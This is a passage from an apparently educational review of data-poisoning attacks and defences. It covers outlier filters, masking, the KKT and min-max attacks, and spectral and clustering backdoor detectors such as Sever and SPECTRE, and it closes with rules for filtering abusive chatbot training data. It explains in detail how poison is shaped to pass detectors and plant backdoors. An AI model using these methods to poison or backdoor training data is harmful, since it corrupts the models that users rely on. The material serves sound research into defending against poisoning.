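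A small rise in percentage points can matter too. If a classifier gets 1 percent of its cases wrong, a rise of 3 points means four times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues accept that the ratio of the new error rate to the old one might be the better measure for security, but they didn't use it.

### When the poison moves the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres. If the estimate comes from the poisoned training data, the attacker can influence the filter as well as the model. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with such a filter, again adding poison equal to 30 percent of the clean data. The error on MNIST-1-7 rose from 1 to 40 percent, compared with an upper limit of 7 percent for a filter that the attacker couldn't influence. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1 to 22 percent.

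This is masking at work. In the earlier example, poison widened the spread that the filter used to recognise outliers. Here it mainly turns the slab. Suppose 150 legitimate emails are centred at (0, 0) and 150 spam emails at (10, 0), and an attacker adds 100 emails at (−10, 10) with the label "spam". These lie on the far side of the legitimate mail, so a classifier that learns from them will start to confuse the classes. With the true centres, the slab score of each poisoned email is

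|(−20, 10) · (10, 0)| = 200

and the filter would easily catch it. But the poison moves the average of all emails labelled spam to (2, 4). The line between the class centres now points in a different direction, and the score becomes

|(−12, 6) · (2, 4)| = |−24 + 24| = 0

The slab filter now scores the poison as perfectly typical spam. The distance filter still has some effect, but the poisoned emails lie only 13.4 from the new centre, compared with 22.4 from the true one. In the MNIST-1-7 experiment, nearly all the poison also sat in one place, beyond the centre of the other class, and the sphere condition wasn't enough to remove it.

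This type of masking takes a lot of poison, though other scores are much easier to mask. Steinhardt and colleagues fitted the filter on poisoned data and could still show that MNIST-1-7 was safe with poison at up to 5 percent of the clean data. A few percent of the points can't move a class average very far if the filter also stops them from being extremely distant.

### Attacks designed to pass five filters

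Koh and colleagues considered 30 percent unrealistic and allowed the attacker at most 3 percent, again as a share of the clean data. They tested five filters, based on the distance, slab, neighbour, SVD and loss scores. The defender fitted each filter on the poisoned data, with the 5 percent cut described earlier. The attacker didn't know which filter the defender would choose, so the poison had to get past all of them.

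Small groups of points can evade the neighbour, SVD and loss scores. Six identical emails are enough to get past the neighbour score, however far they lie from everything else. With SVD, a tight group far from the centre can pull one of the main directions towards itself. With the loss filter, fitting one odd point barely lowers the model's total loss, but fitting one member of a tight group means fitting them all, so their losses fall.

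Koh and colleagues prove that copies of two distinct poisoned points, one for each class, are enough to reproduce any attack on a two-class SVM if F is convex for each class, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each point that is misclassified or too near the boundary pushes the SVM's weights in a direction given by y times x, and the other points don't push at all. Only the sum of the pushes matters, so the attacker can replace ten poisoned points labelled spam with ten copies of their average and get the same model. Convexity ensures that the average also passes the filter. The proof treats F as fixed and allows fractions of a copy, but neither condition matters much in practice. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could get around that by making small random changes to each copy.

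The distance and slab filters are more stable, because 3 percent poison barely moves the class centres. The attacker has to accept their limits and look for the most harmful points inside them:

choose P in F, with εn points, to maximise the test loss of θ̂, where θ̂ minimises the training loss on the clean data and P

Finding the most damaging poison that passes the filter is hard because it involves one optimisation inside another: the attacker has to train a model on each candidate set of poison to measure the damage it does. Koh and colleagues developed three ways to approximate the answer.

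The influence attack estimates how the test loss would change if a poisoned point moved slightly. It then moves the point in the direction that increases the loss, returns it to the nearest point in F if it has left F, and repeats.

In the KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, the attacker first picks decoy weights that give many errors on the test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. At the end of training, the gradients from all the examples and from the penalty on large weights sum to zero, so the attacker looks for poison that would make them sum to zero at the decoy weights.

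The min-max attack builds on the step-by-step method from 2017 but requires the poison to have a low loss under decoy weights. Without that requirement, the loss filter held the error on Enron to 10 percent.

The table gives the defender's best result, which is the lowest error that any of the five filters achieved. The times are how long each attack took to reach 17 percent error on Enron.

| Attack (3% poison) | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time |
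|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 12% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Koh and colleagues report in the summary of their 2022 journal version that their strongest attacks raised the error from 3 to 24 percent on Enron and from 12 to 29 percent on IMDB. Older attacks did much less damage. In the 2018 experiments, for instance, changing labels raised the error on Enron by only 2 percentage points, even when the distance filter was the only defence.

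Poisoning again did less damage on the image datasets. Three percent poison raised the error on Dogfish from 1 to 8 percent and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7, as expected from the limits calculated in 2017. But with all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack raised an SVM's error from 7.5 percent to 13.7 percent against the loss filter and 15.2 percent against the distance filter.

The distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker can change the model as much as they like by placing a point far enough away. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few percentage points. The neighbour and SVD filters did not weaken the attacks.

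The whole-number rule also made poisoning somewhat harder, although it has nothing to do with security. An attacker can calculate the ideal word counts as fractions and then round each one up or down at random, but rounding changes the distances. Suppose a poisoned email has a value of 0.5 for each of 100 words, which gives it a length of 5. After rounding, about 50 of the words have a value of 1 and the length is about 7, which may be too long for the distance filter. Rounding up can also give a point a high loss if the word has a large weight, which is why the loss filter still removed some of the poison on Enron. Koh and colleagues allowed for the extra length from the start, which gained the attacker a few percentage points.

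### How 3 percent poison causes 20 percent more errors

The hinge loss is part of the explanation. If a defender could instead choose the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data, an attacker who added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones could raise the error on the clean training examples by at most 3 percentage points. For every 100 clean examples, the original classifier would make at most 3 extra mistakes, by getting all the poison wrong. Any classifier that replaced it could make no more mistakes in total, so it could make at most 3 more on the clean examples.

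Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is generally too hard, so training programs minimise a substitute such as the hinge loss. A single poisoned point far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can have a loss of 20 and count as much as twenty clean points with a loss of 1. Koh and colleagues suggest using losses with a maximum value, but these are not convex, so training could settle on a poor model, and an attacker could try to cause this.

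They doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. For many common types of data, even a perfect description of what is normal would let an attacker shift the averages by choosing points that are all unusual in the same direction but still believable. A stronger penalty on large weights doesn't help much either. It reduces the effect of any single point, but it raised the error in most of their tests against the distance filter because the model became less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

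The experiments give the attacker a lot of information, including the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about the training method, by training the defender's model with a different loss or with a single pass through the data. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter prevented much of the damage. Its scores depend on the trained model, so an attacker who is wrong about the model can't predict them well. This could help a defender, but only while the attacker remains wrong.

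### Fitting the filter on trusted data

A defender can prevent masking by fitting the filter on trusted data. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, worked out when this makes an attack impossible. In online learning, the model changes slightly after each example, as a spam filter might after each incoming email. The attacker in their analysis knows the filter, can insert poison anywhere in the stream, and wants to move the model's weights to a particular target.

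Researchers studied logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss falls smoothly as an example moves to the correct side. Training on a new example with features x and label +1 moves the weights a little in the direction of x, and a label of −1 moves them in the opposite direction. An attacker limited to points in F, the set the filter accepts, can therefore move the weights only in directions those points allow.

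Suppose each email's position is measured along the line through the two class centres, with legitimate mail centred at −5 and spam at +5. The classifier has a single weight, which starts at zero and becomes positive as it learns that spam lies to the right. The attacker wants to make the weight negative. If the filter passes only points within 4 of their class centre, every email labelled spam lies between 1 and 9 and pushes the weight up. Every email labelled legitimate lies between −9 and −1, and because its position and label are both reversed, it pushes the weight up too. No number of emails can then make the weight negative. But if the filter passes points up to 6 from the centre, an email at −1 labelled spam gets through and pushes the weight down, and enough copies of it will reverse the classifier.

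Wang and colleagues prove general versions of both cases. In the easy case, the number of poisoned points needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so getting ten times closer to the target always takes about the same number of extra points. Between the two cases, attacks range from quick to impossible. A filter that only caps the overall size of the input always falls in the easy case, because it lets through small points in every direction. With the distance filter, the attack becomes easy once the radius is large enough for a class's sphere to include the zero point.

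The impossibility proof covers one target at a time, so an attacker who can't reverse a classifier might still be able to make it worse in some other way.

In their experiments, the attacker's target was the exact reverse of the model that the clean data would have produced. The slab filter worked best, and could make this target unreachable even with a threshold that kept 70 to 80 percent of the clean examples. They then tried a more realistic attacker, who supplied 10 percent of the stream at random moments and wanted the model to make mistakes throughout. The slab filter again worked best. The best thresholds usually kept 70 or 90 percent of the clean examples, since stricter ones removed so much clean data that the model learned slowly.

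The damage also varied by data set. It was smallest on a breast cancer data set with nine features and largest on IMDB. With the weaker filters, poisoning IMDB caused more mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues explain this with two invented tasks in which the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The first task has a single feature, and every clean example teaches the model everything it needs. Clean data therefore repair the damage quickly, and the attacker can't cause mistakes on more than 10 percent of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. Clean data repair the damage too slowly, so the attacker can almost certainly make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples.

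Trusted data protect the filter, but points inside its limits can still do harm. In a 2017 attack on IMDB, poison raised test error from 12 to 23 percent despite a filter based on the true class centres, which no amount of trusted data could have improved on. For the KKT and min-max attacks, Koh and colleagues also chose the poison to pass a filter computed from clean data, so a defender with such a filter would probably have let most of it through.

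Koh and colleagues also make the more practical objection that trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect. They regard it as an open question whether a small trusted set could stop attackers without also rejecting good examples that it doesn't represent. The trusted set is also an obvious target. Clean-label poison could get past the people who check the set, and the defender would then use the poisoned set to decide what normal data look like.

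## Outliers that show only in the group or inside the network

If most clean points lie far from the centre, a distance filter has to accept points at that distance, so poisoned points there can pass. Each poisoned point looks ordinary by itself, but many together change the data in ways a defender can measure.

### Why distance fails in high dimensions

In a clean data set with d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, a typical point lies about √d from the centre. With 10,000 features, that distance is about 100, and nearly all clean points lie at a distance between 98 and 102.

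An attacker now adds poison that makes up 3 percent of the whole set, all of it at one point 100 from the centre. The distance filter gives this poison the same score as a typical clean point. The clean points lie in every direction and largely cancel out in the average, but the poison all lies in one direction, so it moves the mean by 0.03 × 100 = 3.

With d features and a poisoning rate of ε, poison at the typical distance moves the mean by ε√d. The shift stays below 1 only if the poisoning rate is below 1/√d, which is 1 percent for 10,000 features. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives the same limit, up to a constant, for simple outlier removal.

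The poison is much easier to see along the line that joins it to the centre. Nearly all clean points lie within 3 of the centre on that line, and the poison lies at 100. The proofs of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, include a formula for the variance along such a line when the average poisoned point lies a distance Δ from the clean mean:

variance = (1 − ε) · clean variance + ε · poison variance + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

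Here the clean variance is 1 and the poison variance is 0, because all the poison is in one place. The total variance is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.97 × 10,000, or about 292, compared with 1 for clean data alone.

The defender doesn't know which direction to examine, but singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the one with the greatest variance without trying them all. In a clean sample of 10,000 points, chance would raise the largest variance to about 4, so a variance of 292 clearly stands out. The SVD score described earlier assumed that the main directions represent normal data, so a tight group of poisoned points could evade it by pulling one of those directions towards itself. A filter that looks for extreme points along the main direction uses the same pull to detect them.

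### The variance filter and its guarantee

The filter repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean of the remaining points and find v, the direction in which they vary most.
2. Give each point the score τᵢ = ((xᵢ − mean) · v)².
3. Stop if the average score, which is the variance along v, is no larger than clean data could produce.
4. Otherwise pick a random number between 0 and the highest score, drop every point that scores at least that much, and return to step 1.

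In the example, the mean has moved by 3, so the poison is 97 away from it and scores 9,409. Clean points score 10 on average. A random threshold between 0 and 9,409 removes all the poison in the first pass, along with about one clean point in a thousand.

Removing less extreme poison may take several passes. A point's chance of removal is proportional to its score. If the variance is far above what clean data could produce, the poison must account for most of the total score, so each pass removes, on average, more poison than clean data.

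To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the variance low. Let σ² be the largest variance of the clean data in any direction. If a fraction ε of the data is poison at a distance L, it adds roughly εL² to the variance, so L can't be much larger than σ/√ε if the filter is to stop. At that distance, the poison moves the mean by about εL = σ√ε. With 3 percent poison and σ = 1, the shift is 0.17 instead of 3. The guarantee includes a constant that makes the true limit somewhat larger, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of features.

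The guarantee holds even if the attacker has seen all the data and can replace points as well as add them. It requires clean data without very long tails, enough of it to estimate the variances, and a defender who knows roughly how large σ is. The last condition may be hard to meet. A legitimate minority, such as emails in a second language, can also produce one direction with a large variance, and a defender who sets σ too low will start removing the minority's data.

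### Filtering by pull on the model

Sever applies this filter to gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how the example's loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. In linear regression, where the model predicts w · x and the true value is y, the gradient is x(w · x − y), the features multiplied by the error. Poison can change the model substantially only if its gradients are large and point in a common direction, which produces a high variance in that direction.

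The defender trains the model as usual, runs the variance filter on the gradients of all the examples, and retrains on what remains, repeating until the filter finds nothing more to remove. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that in each round, either the filter removes points, most of them poison on average, or the average gradient of the remaining data is close to that of clean data. Training has already brought the remaining data's average gradient near zero, so in the second case the clean average is near zero too, and the model is close to one that clean data could have produced. For convex losses, the model's loss is then near the lowest possible. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because their training can also end at a poor model.

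The experiments used a simpler version of Sever, which removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring points in each round. The tests used Enron data, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features, and the attack method that Koh and colleagues had developed to get past older filters. With poison equal to 1 percent of the clean data, the error rose from 3 percent to at most 7.3 percent with Sever. The worst attacks on the other defences, which included filters based on distance, loss and gradient size, produced errors between 13.4 and 20.5 percent.

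With 3 percent poison, 42 of 48 attacks never pushed the error above 7 percent, but one of the other six raised it to 13.5 percent. In those six, the first model classified some of the poison correctly, and a correctly classified point has a gradient of zero under the hinge loss. These points did damage and received high scores only after the filter had removed the rest of the poison. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4 percent in all six.

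This is good evidence that gradient variance contains information that the older scores miss. But the researchers added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded, and they used the true poisoning rate, which a real defender would have to guess, to set the number of points to remove. They did search for the attack settings that hurt Sever most, but the underlying attack method was not designed for use against Sever.

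The Sever paper also includes a regression test on drug research data, with 3,084 training examples of 410 features each. The poison pushed the model towards predicting the same value for everything. With poison equal to 10 percent of the clean data, the mean squared error was 1.42 with Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 before the attack. Most of the alternatives did worse than no filter because they removed mainly good data, which increased the poison's share of what was left. When there was very little poison, every method brought the error below its level on the original data, apparently by removing some natural outliers.

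### Why a trigger can stand out inside a network

Backdoors are harder to find this way. Tran and colleagues tried methods of this type, a group in which they include Sever, and found that the methods didn't reliably detect backdoor poison. Backdoors are also hard to detect in the raw data, because a trigger may be a single pixel in an image with thousands of brightness values. But a neural network converts its input into a new list of numbers at every layer, and poisoned and clean examples can differ much more in these representations.

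Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled "speed limit", to the training data. The network also trains on ordinary stop signs, from which it learns to count an octagon as evidence against "speed limit". If the octagon counts 5 points against that label, the note has to count more than 5 points for it, or the network will get the poisoned pictures wrong. So the network develops a strong internal signal for the note. Every poisoned picture produces this signal and real speed limit signs don't, which splits the "speed limit" class into two groups.

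A defender can look for the split without knowing what the trigger is, because the poisoned examples only need to share something that the other examples in their class lack.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the untrusted data and record the output of its last hidden layer for every training example. For each class, they then compress each record to ten numbers and use k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the class into two groups.

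K-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The simplest check is their relative size. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 percent poison usually split 85 to 15. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but two of the ten examples scored no more than 0.10, and clean classes reached 0.11.

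The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. The model still classified most legitimate speed limit signs as speed limits, but it classified the poisoned signs as stop signs. This check requires an extra round of training for each group, but it also reveals where the poison came from.

The researchers tested the method on three data sets. In MNIST, the trigger was a pattern of inverted pixels in the corner of a digit. In LISA, a collection of traffic signs filmed from a car, it was the sticky note. In a set of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, it was a made-up signature at the end of a favourable review labelled "negative".

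When poison made up 10 percent of each digit class, the clusters separated it from the clean digits with 99.97 percent accuracy, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, the method made no mistakes with 15 or 33 percent of the class poisoned. It also separated all 479 poisoned reviews from 4,798 real ones. A defender who looked at the most typical words in the smaller group would have seen the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

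To test whether a class with several natural subgroups would confuse the method, the researchers merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. Its accuracy was still 99.9 percent. Their explanation is that the network had to learn to tell fours from sevens, but not sevens from eights, which shared a label.

To repair a model, the researchers gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training. With 33 percent poison, the error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits was 31 to 35 percent before the repair, depending on the class, and at most 1.6 percent afterwards.

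These are large amounts of poison. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor when poison made up 10 percent of the class or less, so they had no smaller successful attack to detect. They also wrote that they saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around the defence.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues apply the variance filter to representations. For each class, they subtract the average representation, find the direction of greatest variance, and score each example by its squared position along that direction. If they expect at most m poisoned examples, they drop the 1.5m with the highest scores in each class and train a new network on the rest.

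They prove that the method can separate the two groups if each has a variance of at most σ² in every direction and their means are at least σ√(6/ε) apart. With 10 percent poison in a class, the means must be 7.7σ apart. The required distance rises to 24.5σ at 1 percent and 173σ for a single poisoned image among 5,000. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows why small amounts of poison are hard to find.

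The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. The poison was 250 or 500 photographs from another class, equal to 5 or 10 percent of the clean images in the target class, each marked with a pixel or a small shape. In one case, marked pictures of cars were labelled "cat". Adding these pictures raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the main direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

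In the main results, between 74 and 99.9 percent of the triggered test images fooled the network before filtering. After one round of filtering and retraining, the rate was at most 1 percentage point higher than for a network trained on clean data. The filter often found every poisoned image. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working.

The method also worked on mixed classes. When cats and dogs were merged into a single class of pets, at most six poisoned images remained in any test. But the filter discards a lot of clean data, because it removes the same number of images from every class, including those that contain no poison. With m = 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so it discards at least 3,500 of the 50,000 clean images.

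### SPECTRE and directions with little natural variation

The filter can also miss poison when clean data varies more in another direction. Suppose the pictures in a class have very different backgrounds, so their variance in one direction is 400. In another direction, the clean variance is only 1, and the poison lies 10 from the clean mean. If the poison is 2 percent of the class, it raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 3. The filter uses the direction with a variance of 400, so it removes pictures with unusual backgrounds instead of the poison.

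Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this happens often. On CIFAR-10, 125 images with a one-pixel trigger were enough for a 63 percent attack success rate. The spectral filter failed with between 64 and 256 poisoned images. It even made the backdoor stronger, because it removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in.

Their remedy is to rescale the data so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. If μ̂ and Σ̂ are estimates of the clean mean and covariance (the table of variances and of how features vary together), each representation h becomes

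h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (h − μ̂)

In the example, the variance is then 1 in the background direction and still about 3 in the poisoned direction, so the poisoned direction is now the main one.

The defender has no clean data from which to compute μ̂ and Σ̂, so Hayase and colleagues use robust estimators, which stay close to the clean values even when some of the data are poison. For d features, the number of examples these estimators need grows with d²/ε², but each class had only 5,000 images and each representation had 4,096 features. SPECTRE therefore first compresses the representations to a smaller number of main directions. Keeping too few may lose the direction that contains the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimates unreliable. Hayase and colleagues report that even a moderate choice of 60 directions can fail completely, and they provide a procedure for choosing the number.

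The last step is a new score. An attacker can use several different triggers, so that the poison spreads over several directions and a filter that examines only one will miss part of it. Adding up all directions equally has the opposite problem, since the poison may affect only one of many. SPECTRE uses a compromise:

score = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data with the poison included, I is the covariance that clean data would have, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. Directions with more variance than expected get more weight. With α = 0, every direction counts equally, and with a very large α, only the direction with the most variance counts. The experiments used α = 4. In a test with 250 poisoned images that used two different pixels, this left 30 of them in the data, compared with 69 when every direction counted equally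 and 97 when only the direction with the most variance counted.

In the one-pixel test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every amount of poison. It still needs an estimate of the poisoning rate, and the theory behind its estimators assumes that clean representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, which real ones may not. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a separate test of SPECTRE on distilled data, small artificial training sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poison on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but failed on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image collection, its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent, even though the testers had specified which class to search.

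### Poison that sits next to its target

All these methods need a group. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that one poisoned image can be enough when the defender adapts an already trained network, compared with about 50 when the network is trained from scratch. Their attack makes the network misclassify one chosen picture, such as one of an aeroplane, and needs no trigger. The poison is a correctly labelled picture of a frog, altered so slightly that a person still sees a frog. Inside the network, however, its representation lies close to that of the aeroplane. When the network learns to label this picture a frog, it therefore tends to label the aeroplane a frog too.

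*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example in the network's representation and drops the example if its label isn't the most common one among them. Paudice and colleagues had compared labels with neighbours in the original features, but using the representation can reveal the poisoned frog, because its neighbours there are mostly aeroplanes. If k is more than twice the number of poisoned examples, the poisoned examples can't form a majority among the neighbours, however close together they are.

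They tested this on CIFAR-10 against 16 sets of 50 poisoned images. The filter found 799 of the 800 and removed 0.6 percent of the clean images, and none of the attacks worked afterwards. A distance filter, which removes the images furthest from their class centre, found only 395. Against a second attack, which surrounds the target with five poisoned images, the first filter found all 510 poisoned images in 102 sets but removed 4.3 percent of the clean ones. The distance filter found 509 but removed 9.1 percent of the clean images.

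The defender has to choose k without knowing how much poison there is. Peri and colleagues recommend between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class. A tight cluster of poison can still pass if k is smaller, and if k is much larger, the neighbourhood includes so many other classes that the filter starts removing good examples. Small classes are also a problem, because they may have too few genuine examples to outnumber the poison near them. In their tests, copying examples from the small classes until all classes were the same size restored almost perfect protection.

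*Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which presents a stronger attack of the same kind, found that the poison usually passed the filter when it outnumbered the examples in the target's true class. The filter was also weaker when the target belonged to none of the classes in the training data. In one test, stopping the attack entirely required discarding more than 70 images from a small fine-tuning set, 45 of them clean.

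Attackers can combine this approach with a trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that have correct labels and no visible trigger but lie close to triggered images in the network's representation. The experimenters specified which class the spectral filter should examine. That class contained 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter flagged 135. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found about half of the poisoned images.

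### When the poison does not separate

By 2021, the best filters appeared to find nearly all ordinary backdoor poison. They all relied on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups in the network's representation, a property called latent separability. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) questioned whether the groups must separate. They suggested that separation occurs because the network learns an overpowering signal for the trigger, or a shortcut that ignores the rest of the picture. They then designed poison that forces the network to use the trigger together with the picture's normal content.

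The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, where 150 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned and given a false label. In the last three columns, the first number is the percentage of these images that the filter removed, and the second is the attack success rate after retraining.

| Type of poison | Success without a filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
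| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 100 / 1.1 | 98.0 / 1.3 | 100 / 0.8 |
| Faint blended image | 89.0% | 0 / 87.8 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 96.4 / 5.7 |
| New design, blended | 76.5% | 0 / 76.0 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 6.9 / 69.0 |
| New design, patch | 97.5% | 0 / 97.5 | 10.0 / 93.1 | 0 / 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96 percent of the poison from each of the six older attacks in the study, while discarding only 0.2 percent of the clean images. It was nearly useless against the new designs. A fourth filter, SCAn, found none of the new poison. Activation clustering had already failed against the 2017 blended-image attack, probably because 150 poisoned images were too few to determine how k-means divided a class of 5,000.

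The share of poison removed can be a poor guide to whether an attack still works. Spectral signatures removed about 63 percent of the poison from two of the older attacks. The success rate of the attack that used a different trigger in each image dropped from 95.3 to 1.1 percent, but the rate for the attack whose trigger works on only one class of images stayed at 96.4 percent. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same in both cases, and a defender can't tell from the filter's output whether the attack has been stopped.

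The new attacks have limits too. The blended version succeeded less often as a trade-off for staying hidden, and both became much easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 poisoned images with a false label. Qi and colleagues also drew the best possible boundary between poisoned and clean images, using their knowledge of which were which, and the two groups still differed somewhat. So the representation may contain enough information for a better filter, but nobody has shown how to find that boundary without already knowing which images are poisoned.

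*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that detecting a backdoor isn't a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature that predicts a label. If every picture of a boat in the data contains water, a network may well learn to treat water as a sign of a boat, and no statistic can establish whether someone planned that association. A defender can still choose which assumption to make, and a good one would be hard for the attacker to violate without weakening the backdoor.

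### Work since 2025

Researchers still use these filters. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes poison much as the 2018 papers did, as a common direction or a separate group in the representation. It puts more emphasis on checking pre-trained encoders, the ready-made networks that many developers now use to produce representations. If the encoder itself has a backdoor, cleaning the developer's own data may not help.

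*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also applies the method to models trained on computer code. Every attack in its experiments succeeded 100 percent of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. By the formula above, a guarantee at that rate requires the means to be about three times as far apart as at the 10 percent rate common in the early image experiments.

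Other defences look for outliers among whole classes. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calculates, for each class, the smallest change in the representation that would make the network assign other inputs to that class. A backdoor makes its target class easier to reach, so this change should be unusually small there. The defender flags any class whose change is too many standard deviations below the mean. With only ten classes, masking keeps a single outlier within three standard deviations of the mean, so the threshold has to depend on the data set.

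Uneven class sizes still cause difficulties, and *RPP* (2026) proposes a certified detector for backdoor poison in data with this imbalance. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) considers an attack with no trigger. The attacker hides an extra class inside an existing one, for instance by labelling pictures of a certain drone as "bird", and the network learns to classify every such drone as a bird. Someone with the training data might find the drones by clustering the images labelled "bird". The paper's detection method is for people who have only the finished model and so can't filter the training data.

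## Rules against sexist and abusive language in training data

A data constraint can work where outlier filters fail because it doesn't depend on poisoned examples standing out from the rest, but writing one is difficult. Lowd suggested removing language that people consider sexist. A program can't test for that directly, so someone has to replace "sexist" with a property it can check, and attackers can then look for sexist text that lacks this property.

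### Four ways to write the rule

Suppose a chatbot retrains every night on the 10,000 messages it received that day, and 100 trolls each sent 30 of them. Ten of each troll's messages contain a slur, ten insult women in ordinary words, and ten politely claim that women make poor engineers.

The simplest rule rejects any message that contains a word on a banned list. A list of slurs removes 1,000 of the trolls' messages, but the other 2,000 make up 22 percent of the remaining data. UC San Diego's *Cleaning up Online Bots' Act-- and Speech* (2022) points out that word lists miss words that become offensive only in combination. A pattern list adds templates, such as "women can't" followed by any verb. It can reject sentences whose separate words are all harmless, but only if someone thought of the combination in advance.

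A toxicity classifier covers more wordings. Its makers ask people to label thousands of comments, then train a model that gives any new text z a score f(z) between 0 and 1. The rule is to

keep z only if f(z) < c

where c is the cut-off. If the makers finished training the classifier before the trolls arrived, a flood of abuse changes neither f nor c. A good classifier would remove the insults as well as the slurs. That leaves the 1,000 polite messages, or 12.5 percent of the remaining data. Lowering c might catch some of those too, but it would also remove more harmless messages.

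The defender can also drop everything from users who send more than a set number of messages that break any of the rules above. With a limit of five flagged messages, this removes all messages from the 100 trolls, including any that are polite or useful. Trolls can evade the limit by opening more accounts and sending only a few messages from each. For web text, the same rule can exclude a whole forum or site.

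A fourth kind of rule limits proportions across the whole corpus. It might cap "he" and "she" each at 60 percent of the sentences about any occupation. This targets stereotypes that no single sentence expresses. One story that calls a nurse "she" is harmless, but if almost every story about a nurse does so, a model trained on them learns that nurses are women.

A limit on proportions does little against abuse, because most abusive messages don't mention an occupation. The rule can also fail when they do. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about nurses with "he" and 1,000 with "she", and an attacker adds 8,000 insulting ones with "she". To get back to 60 percent, the program deletes "she" sentences at random until 1,500 remain. About 1,333 of these are the attacker's, so insults still make up more than half of the sentences about nurses, and about 833 of the genuine "she" sentences are gone.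 This kind of rule also lacks the main advantage of a data constraint, because whether a sentence stays depends on what else is in the corpus.

### Sentences that the rules get wrong

*How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by the makers of the free toxicity classifier Detoxify, describes one of the classifier's mistakes. Detoxify gave the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7 percent, but the score was 0.05 percent without the word "stupid". Almost any cut-off would reject the first version and keep the second, though neither would teach a chatbot to abuse anyone.

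The makers noticed that an insult or swear word nearly always produces a high score, whatever the writer meant. A classifier can therefore behave much like a word list without being given one. It can also learn to give harmless words high scores. One user of Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit helped create, reported that "I am a woman who is deaf" scored high and "I am a man" scored low.

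A list of banned patterns also removes sexist remarks that people quote in order to criticise them. For example, it would remove "My manager said women can't do maths, so I reported him", even though the speaker is objecting to sexism. An exception for quotations would be easy to exploit, because trolls could present all their abuse as quotation. A classifier that considers the whole sentence may do better if its training data included enough criticism of this kind.

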